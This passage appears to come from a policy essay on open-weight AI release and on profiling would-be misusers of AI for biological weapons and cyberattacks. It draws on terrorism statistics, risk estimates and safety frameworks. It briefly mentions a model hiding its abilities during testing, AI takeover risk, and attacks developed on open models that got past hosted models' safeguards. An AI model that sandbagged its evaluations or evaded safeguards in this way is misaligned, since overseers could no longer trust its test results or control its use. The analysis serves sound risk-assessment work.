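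The levels can also be misapplied. Zhang describes the researcher as having little experience with AI beyond consumer chatbots, which fits level 1 for technical sophistication better than the level 2 he assigns. This matters for open release because a person at level 1 would need somebody else to set up the model.

The scheme is still useful for designing tests. For the researcher, Zhang suggests giving people with doctorates a long planning task instead of quizzing novices. His other example is a group of five criminals who want money within a week and know little about their target. For them, he would test whether the model speeds up research on the target and makes particular attack methods easier to carry out.

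He proposes that developers put full profiles in their safety frameworks and explain in each model's documentation how the tests matched those profiles. An independent body would check this and keep a public register, with sensitive details removed. Developers would file the profiles before they knew the results, as medical researchers register trials in advance. A company could then no longer present a reassuring result from tests on novices as evidence about everyone.

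### What governments ask for

Governments have mostly required developers to disclose how they manage risk. Zhang cites California's SB 53, which makes large developers publish their methods for governing and reducing risks, and the documentation duties in the European Union's AI Act. He finds that on weapons and cyberattacks, governments have largely enforced transparency without requiring specific technical measures. These rules leave developers a lot of freedom in how they describe a misuser.

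The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. It covers both open-weight and hosted models, and Özcan and colleagues note that it acknowledges how little developers can monitor misuse of published weights. The code encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model, which means anticipating misusers rather than responding to them.

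Özcan and colleagues describe less specific arrangements elsewhere as of mid-2025. American developers had a voluntary risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. President Trump had withdrawn the reporting requirements President Biden introduced in 2023. China's 2023 rules on generative AI applied to both open and closed models but dealt mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. Britain tested advanced models but had no rules aimed at open-weight ones.

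Some of the clearest support for describing misusers comes from outside AI law. Zhang points to ISO 31010, an international risk assessment standard, under which identifying a risk includes understanding its source and how the harm would come about. For deliberate misuse, the source is a person. He also cites a report from an unofficial US–China dialogue run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. Its participants concluded that misuse risk depends on the misuser's skills and equipment and the surrounding rules, as well as on the model.

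### Whether safety research could justify the deaths

Thresholds and profiles help a developer estimate harm, but the developer must still decide how much harm is worth accepting. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that open-weight models able to help amateurs significantly with biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation. He still thought in 2025 that releasing them would probably do more good than harm.

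Greenblatt valued each life at $1 million to $10 million and put the yearly damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion. Ordinary economic benefits would have to add 0.1% to 1% to GDP to offset this, and he doubted that open weights would add so much. The case for release therefore depends on reducing the risk he fears most, which is that very powerful AI will escape human control and kill most or all people. Open weights may help to prevent this because researchers outside the big companies can study the models closely and alter them freely. Open models also make the public more aware of what AI can do.

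He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. On these figures, a year of open release would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the larger danger by one part in 16,000.

Greenblatt didn't campaign for such releases. He called them "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain, and thought a company making the decision alone would be acting aggressively. He advised people worried mainly about losing control of AI to press companies to keep their safety promises and be honest about the dangers, rather than spend their effort opposing these releases.

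The estimate of 100,000 deaths may be too high. Righetti's central inputs imply about 30,000 extra deaths a year from lone actors and small groups once AI can coach novices well. Greenblatt's estimate also assumes that no comparable open-weight model exists and that safeguards on hosted models work. But one reader thought his figure for the added chance of a pandemic, somewhat more than 0.1% a year, was too low.

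His argument applies only to models that help amateurs. When he wrote, he thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that o3 could already do so if used skilfully. The later laboratory trial, in which novices gained no significant benefit from leading mid-2025 models, makes that less likely.

Another reader replied that safety researchers had hardly used the largest open-weight models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could release small models and withhold the most capable ones with little loss to research. Greenblatt answered that researchers did use some fairly large models and would probably move to bigger ones, but he accepted that the benefit to safety research was uncertain. Companies could also provide much of that benefit by giving outside researchers better access to hosted models, and he agreed that this would weaken the case for open release.

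Open release could increase the danger he most wants to reduce. It may help more people speed up AI development in general, which he thought was probably harmful on balance. One commenter feared that a dangerous model might hide its abilities during testing, and that its developer would then publish it and be unable to contain it. An effect of one part in 16,000 is too small to measure, so nobody can check whether open release makes a takeover more or less likely.

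Greenblatt expected open release to become a bad idea once models could greatly speed up AI research or survive and copy themselves without human help. He also thought it would probably be harmful once they could help invent new biological weapons, because the expected deaths would be much higher.

In the meantime, he wanted developers of open-weight models at this level to remove virology from the training data and support better screening of DNA orders. OpenAI's experience suggests that mild filtering isn't enough. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets before training gpt-oss. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI hadn't cut this way.

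## Whether any single profile of the misuser can be right

Amodei's argument is about individuals, each of whom has a motive, an ability, both or neither. Most developers' thresholds also describe one kind of person at a time. But attackers can work together, want different things, change their methods, and face defenders who may have the same models. The people who do the most damage with AI may also be insiders.

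### Groups that combine motive and skill

Motive and ability may be negatively correlated among individuals, but a group can bring together someone who wants to kill and someone who knows how. The skilled member doesn't have to share the motive at first. The person who wants to kill may pay, deceive or threaten them, or slowly win them over, as Aum Shinrikyo did with its scientists.

The earlier example of Amodei's argument had 1,000 willing people and 100,000 able ones among a billion adults, with an expected overlap of 0.01 people. Suppose each willing person approaches ten able ones, and one in 10,000 of those agrees to help. The expected number of capable pairs is then one, a hundred times the expected number of people who are both willing and able. But if one in five of the people approached goes to the police, the expected number of unreported pairs falls to 0.13.

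American terrorism cases show an advantage to working in groups and a risk in extensive preparation. START's *Temporal Sequencing, Incident Sophistication, and Terrorist Outcomes* (2016), a brief from a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, covers 504 plots between 1980 and 2015. People acting alone carried out 50% of their plots at least in part, compared with 61% for groups of two or three and 73% for groups of four or more. But only 23% of plots with more than ten known preparatory acts succeeded, compared with 68% of those with two or fewer. The researchers suggest that groups do better because members share the preparations and each attracts less attention, but they call this largely conjecture. The comparison doesn't adjust for the kind of attack, so groups may also have chosen easier ones.

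*Differences between lone, pair and group terror attackers analysed in study* (Jacques, 2024) reports a similar result among more than 140 people convicted of extremist offences in England and Wales. About 30% of the lone attackers completed their plans, compared with about 40% of those in pairs or groups.

Meetings give the police a chance to detect or infiltrate a plot. Smith, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Patterns of Lone Actor Terrorism in the United States*, counted 8.4 known preparatory acts per incident for groups and 2.5 for lone actors, and many of the groups' acts were meetings. START (2017) found that 82% of jihadist plots in the United States were wholly or partly foiled, mostly with the help of surveillance or informants. A biological attack would need a lot of preparation, so the low success rate of plots with many preparatory acts is probably the better guide to its chance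 of success.

A capable model could replace the skilled recruit, and an attacker who runs it on a private computer doesn't have to trust anyone with the plan. In the example, capable individuals and unreported pairs together number 0.14 before AI. If AI gives a tenth of adults the ability, 100 willing individuals have it. That is about a 700-fold increase, compared with 10,000-fold when only individuals are counted. Counting groups therefore makes today's risk higher than Amodei's argument implies and the proportional increase from AI smaller, but the number of capable attackers after AI is at least as large as in his argument.

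Open weights also let people combine their skills without meeting. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, divides the users of open models into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced actors with means comparable to a developer's. It treats the interaction between these levels as more important than any one of them, because a capable team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered copy for ordinary users. The team may only have wanted a model that answers every question. A developer that profiled such a team and a violent ordinary user separately would miss the danger, because the team has no harmful motive and the user lacks the ability.

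### Different harms, different people

How skill relates to motive depends on the type of harm, and a figure that combines all harms can hide this. Suppose that among 10,000 skilled people, 100 extort money and none wants to kill, while among 10,000 unskilled people, ten extort money and one other wants to kill. Skilled people are then about nine times as likely to be misusers, but the only person who wants to kill is unskilled.

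| Misuser | Source of ability | Source of motive | What open weights could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone killer | Usually missing | Grievance, ideology or instability | A lot, if the model can teach a novice |
| Ransomware gang | Learned or bought | Money, which skill makes easier to earn | Cheaper labour, and no account to ban |
| State weapons programme | Hired | Government policy | Little for a state with its own advanced models, more for others |
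| Insider | The job, which also provides access | May arise long after training | Little, because access matters more than advice |

A state can hire biologists who believe they are defending their country, so it doesn't have to find one who wants to kill. Fear of retaliation restrains it more than its employees' personalities do. State programmes also vary enormously in resources. Righetti cites estimates of $30 million for South Africa's biological weapons programme, $80 million for Iraq's and $35 billion for the Soviet Union's.

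In a talk called *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo says that military programmes have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, and that this might reverse the usual conclusion about open release. He reasons that states with such programmes will have advanced AI whether or not anyone publishes weights, so publication could mainly help defenders. This is plausible for China or the United States, but less so for a state that can't train a good model and that foreign companies refuse to serve. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

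Even within terrorism, the typical attacker depends on what researchers count. Smith and colleagues found that lone actors made up 6% of American terrorists but were responsible for 25% of incidents. START's 2016 brief, which uses a larger sample from the same database, found that people acting alone were responsible for 43%. The lone actors in the smaller sample were also better educated than group members. One would expect the opposite if organisations pick the most capable volunteers, but many American groups may have had too few volunteers to choose from.

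These differences limit how far Amodei's argument extends, but they don't refute it, since his main concern is mass killing by individuals. He applies the argument to any field where causing great destruction requires great skill, yet states and gangs can hire skilled people, and criminals can make a living from hacking. To estimate the overall harm, a developer has to assess each kind separately and add the results.

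### Steps that depend on each other

An attack takes several steps. Multiplying the average chances of passing each step gives a simple estimate of the overall chance of success, but that estimate is too low if the same people tend to pass every step.

Suppose 1,000 people attempt a task with two steps. A hundred of them are highly capable and have an 80% chance at each step, while the other 900 have a 5% chance. The average chance at each step is 12.5%. Multiplying 12.5% by 12.5% gives 1.6%, or about 16 successes. In fact, the capable people would produce 64 successes and the others about two, for a total of 66. The correct calculation is:

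chance of passing both steps = chance of passing the first × chance of passing the second among those who passed the first

About 125 people pass the first step, and 80 of them are highly capable, so the average chance of passing the second step in this group is 53%. The error from multiplying the averages grows quickly with more steps. With four steps, this method predicts 0.24 successes, but the expected number is 41.

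Righetti makes the same point about laboratory work. He takes a procedure with 14 difficult steps and borrows a 3% error rate from surgery, which gives a 65% chance of completing every step if the steps are independent. He warns that this is too low, because a surgeon who has succeeded at ten operations is probably better than average and so more likely than average to succeed at the eleventh. He also used error rates from other technical work to estimate science graduates' chance of making a virus, and got about 0.02%, far below the 1% he adopted. Treating the steps as independent may explain part of that gap. He raised his estimate of operational success because people who had already succeeded in the laboratory were likely to be more able, but he notes that this adjustment would be unnecessary if they had succeeded mostly by luck.

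Ignoring the dependence between steps can also exaggerate what AI adds. Suppose a model gives all 1,000 people an 80% chance at the first step but doesn't help with the second. The number who pass the first step rises from 125 to 800, but total successes rise only from 66 to 100, because most of the extra people fail the second step. Multiplying the averages would instead give a rise from 16 to 100, which understates today's risk by three-quarters and makes the model's effect look more than twice as large as it is. If the model raised everyone's chance to 80% at both steps, there would be 640 successes.

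Active Site's laboratory trial of novices gives some evidence of this pattern. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that people with language models had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 monitored steps, but were no more likely to finish the three core tasks. An analysis of all the tasks combined suggested that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range of 0.7 to 2.6 includes the possibility of no benefit. The statistical model that best predicted the results allowed for differences in individual skill across tasks. Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial can't show how strong the dependence is.

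Hong and colleagues suggest that people who reach later steps may be more likely to finish eventually. If so, a model that seems to make little difference over eight weeks could matter more to someone who keeps trying.

### Misusers who adapt

Safeguards give misusers a reason to change their behaviour, which can make a profile out of date. In 1992 the American far right began promoting "leaderless resistance", in which people attack without belonging to an organised cell. Smith and colleagues explain that this reduced leaders' legal liability and made informants less useful. START suggests that the high failure rate of complicated plots may be one reason many terrorists have moved towards simpler attacks on softer targets.

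People who misuse AI can also switch between models. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes research in which attacks developed with the help of open-weight models also got past the safeguards on hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Publishing one model can therefore weaken the protection of others. Rescorla (2026) thinks it is impractical to prevent misuse by sophisticated users. If he is right, safeguards mainly affect people with less skill or patience, and a developer can't assume that the people it stops are typical of those who want to do harm.

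However, adapting usually makes attackers less likely to succeed or limits the harm they can do. Plotters who act alone to avoid informants succeed less often than groups. Someone who abandons a biological attack for a shooting may still kill people, but won't start an epidemic. Suppose 100 people each have a 1% chance of killing 100,000 others, for an expected 100,000 deaths. If a safeguard leads 90 of them to commit shootings that each kill ten people, expected deaths fall to 10,900, even though nobody has given up violence.

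The safeguard achieves much less if a person whom the model refuses to help can download an equally capable and dangerous one instead. Changes to the model matter too, and Tse and colleagues recommend retesting it after any important change to its training, its tools or how people access it.

### Defenders with the same model

Supporters of open release point out that a published model reaches everyone. Companies that make DNA to order, hospitals and police can get it on the same day as a terrorist, and people with good intentions greatly outnumber those who want to cause a disaster.

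Additional defenders help only if they stop attacks. People who use the model to write recipes and company reports don't add to these defences, however many there are. If a release leads to ten times as many capable attempts, defenders have to stop nine-tenths of the attempts that would previously have succeeded to keep the risk the same. Three new layers of defence that each stopped half of the attempts that reached it would let one in eight through, and the risk would still be 25% higher than before.

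A small gap in the defences may also be enough for an attacker. If 10,000 computer networks share a flaw and 99% fix it within a month, 100 remain open. An attacker who needs one particular network then has a 1% chance of finding it open, while one who will accept any network can search for any of those 100.

Seger and colleagues use five questions from Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, two AI governance researchers, to judge whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. The first column of answers summarises their reasoning about ordinary software, and the second applies the same questions to biology.

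| Question | Ordinary software | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get the knowledge anyway? | Often, because flaws are easy to find | Experts often would, novices less often |
| Can each side use it? | Yes, with a computer and some skill | Only with equipment, materials and practice |
| Do more people help to find a defence? | Yes, many can find or repair flaws | To some extent, but tests need specialists |
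| Is there a complete solution? | Usually | Seldom at first |
| Does the solution spread easily? | Yes, through automatic updates | Slowly, through factories and clinics |

Biological defence is especially slow. The first widely used COVID-19 vaccines were authorised about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, and many countries waited longer for doses. AI may shorten the research, but factories and clinics will still need time. Until a vaccine is available, a pathogen from a single successful attack can keep spreading, however many people are working on a defence.

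Cyber defenders can respond faster, though openness may help them less with AI than it has with ordinary software. Seger and colleagues tentatively conclude that publishing highly capable models favours attackers. Flaws in these models are hard to repair completely, and people who want a forbidden function have reason to refuse an update that removes it. Zhang reports that experts in early polls also lean towards attackers having the advantage in cybersecurity, at least in the short term. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that the balance between attack and defence depends on how people develop, use and control the technology, and can differ between fields.

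If defenders mainly need time, the developer can give them the model first. Security researchers often report a software flaw privately and publish the details after a fixed period, commonly 90 days. Z.AI did something similar with its open-weight model GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues say vetted security partners tested the model first, wider hosted access followed, and the company published the weights after its safety evaluations. Ninety days would achieve much less in biology, where defenders may need years to improve the screening of DNA orders and develop ways to detect outbreaks earlier.

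A developer can also give defenders special access to a hosted model without publishing its weights. But public weights reach defenders the developer would never have thought to approach, and those who can't send confidential information to a supplier. Defenders' need for access is therefore a reason to share capable models widely, but it is a reason to publish weights only to the extent that other kinds of access would leave out important defenders.

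### Powerful institutions and accidents

"Misuse" can refer to two problems. AI may let weak people do great harm, or it may give people who are already powerful much more control over everyone else. Training a model to refuse requests about weapons helps with the first problem but does little about a government that uses AI to suppress its opponents, or a company leader who controls the model's training. Strong safeguards may still make it harder for a leader to act secretly if several people have to approve any version without them.

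Seger and colleagues note that AI makes it cheaper for governments to monitor people and analyse the results, and that both dictatorships and democracies are adopting such tools. A profile of the misuser as a violent outsider would not cover this harm.

Open release could prevent a few companies or governments from controlling the best models. But it also gives those models to repressive governments, and no supplier could then cut off their access. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay about ways advanced AI could go badly wrong, describes the conflict between restricting open models, which may reduce some risks, and spreading access more widely out of fear of concentrated power. A developer that withholds weights because of terrorists should therefore also consider how much power it keeps by doing so.

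Accidents don't require a motive. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, several times as many as all the biological attacks in the Global Terrorism Database combined.

AI models can also cause accidents, a risk that a better estimate of terrorists' motives would not reduce. Tse and colleagues explain that further training on harmless material can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards, and that a flaw in a popular open-weight model can spread to many products built on it. The developer then has to rely on other people to install any fix.

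### Whether uncertainty should delay a release

Some people think developers should wait because the threat is so complex that nobody can set an upper limit on the risk. Seger and colleagues argue that some highly capable models will be too dangerous to publish, "at least initially", and may become safe later as defences improve. After testing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic warned that it might soon be difficult or impossible to rule out the next level of danger with existing methods.

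Taken literally, however, this argument would prevent almost every release, because nobody can prove an exact upper limit for a weak model either. Marginal risk is a more practical guide. If people can already download an equally capable model, another one adds little risk. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the best hosted ones, and lighter checks for those well behind. They also want developers to review their thresholds periodically, because small increases in risk add up.

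The view that speculation about attackers shouldn't block a technology with known benefits also depends on a guess about attackers, namely that they are too few or too incompetent to matter. Even the most likely guess can be a poor basis for a decision when a less likely possibility would be far worse.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that a release would cause ten deaths a year and a 10% chance that it would cause 10,000. The most likely result is ten, but the expected number is 1,009. If the release would also save 200 lives a year, it would do more harm than good on average. With only a 1% chance of the worse result, expected deaths would be about 110 and the release would be worthwhile. The decision changes at a chance of about 2%, and no existing test can measure the chance that precisely.

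Delaying a release is most useful if it will reveal which case is true or make the worse one less harmful. A year's delay might allow a proper laboratory trial or give companies time to fix software. If nobody uses the year to learn or prepare, the delay only postpones both the benefits and the harm. A developer that delays a release should therefore say what it expects to change in the meantime.

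Tse and colleagues set their thresholds by comparing the danger from a model with society's capacity to prevent harm and recover from it, so the same model could be too dangerous today and acceptable in a few years. They sort models into three zones. A model in the green zone can be fully released if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even after people alter it. Yellow means staged or restricted release, and red means no release until a new assessment. The zones give developers more choices than publishing or withholding the weights, but developers still have to judge who might use the model and what those people might do.

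### Using several profiles

Comparing several explicit profiles can show which assumption a decision depends on. The table gives invented figures for a model whose developer will accept at most one additional successful attack every 50 years. The figures include only people or groups who would succeed if they tried.

| Profile | Number the model makes able to succeed | Attempts per million a year | Average time between added attacks |
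|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | 100,000 people | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1,000 to 100 years |
| Trained biologist | 20,000 people | 0.003 to 3 | 17,000 to 17 years |
| Small group | 2,000 groups | 0.1 to 1 | 5,000 to 500 years |
| All three | – | – | 800 to 14 years |

A developer that considered only novices would publish the model, because even at the higher attempt rate they would add one attack every 100 years. The full table shows that the total could exceed the limit, depending on biologists' motives. Another trial with novices couldn't settle whether it does. Evidence that biologists make at most 0.3 attempts per million people a year would show that the total is within the limit, because it would then be at most one added attack every 56 years.

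Different profiles also call for different safeguards. Removing biological knowledge from a model may stop a novice but not an expert, who already has much of it. Checks on laboratory staff may stop an insider but do nothing about a ransomware gang. If a developer writes down its profiles, outsiders can see which misusers it has planned for and which it has ignored.

Developers could also compare their results more easily if they published their profiles of the misuser. In Zhang's example, six agencies rated companies' environmental and social conduct, and the correlations between their scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, partly because the agencies assessed different things. Two AI developers that test for "biological risk" with different misusers in mind may disagree for the same reason. The published profiles would show whether they disagreed about the model or about the people using it,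 though they wouldn't make the developers agree.

Even a list of profiles can miss how harms make one another worse. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes how problems such as disinformation and concentrated power could interact to cause a catastrophe that none would have caused alone. Similarly, a cyberattack on hospitals would be far deadlier during an epidemic. Adding up separate estimates of the harm from each profile would leave out this extra harm, so developers also need to test combinations of profiles. A company may also leave its own leaders off the list, which is a reason for outsiders to choose some of the profiles.
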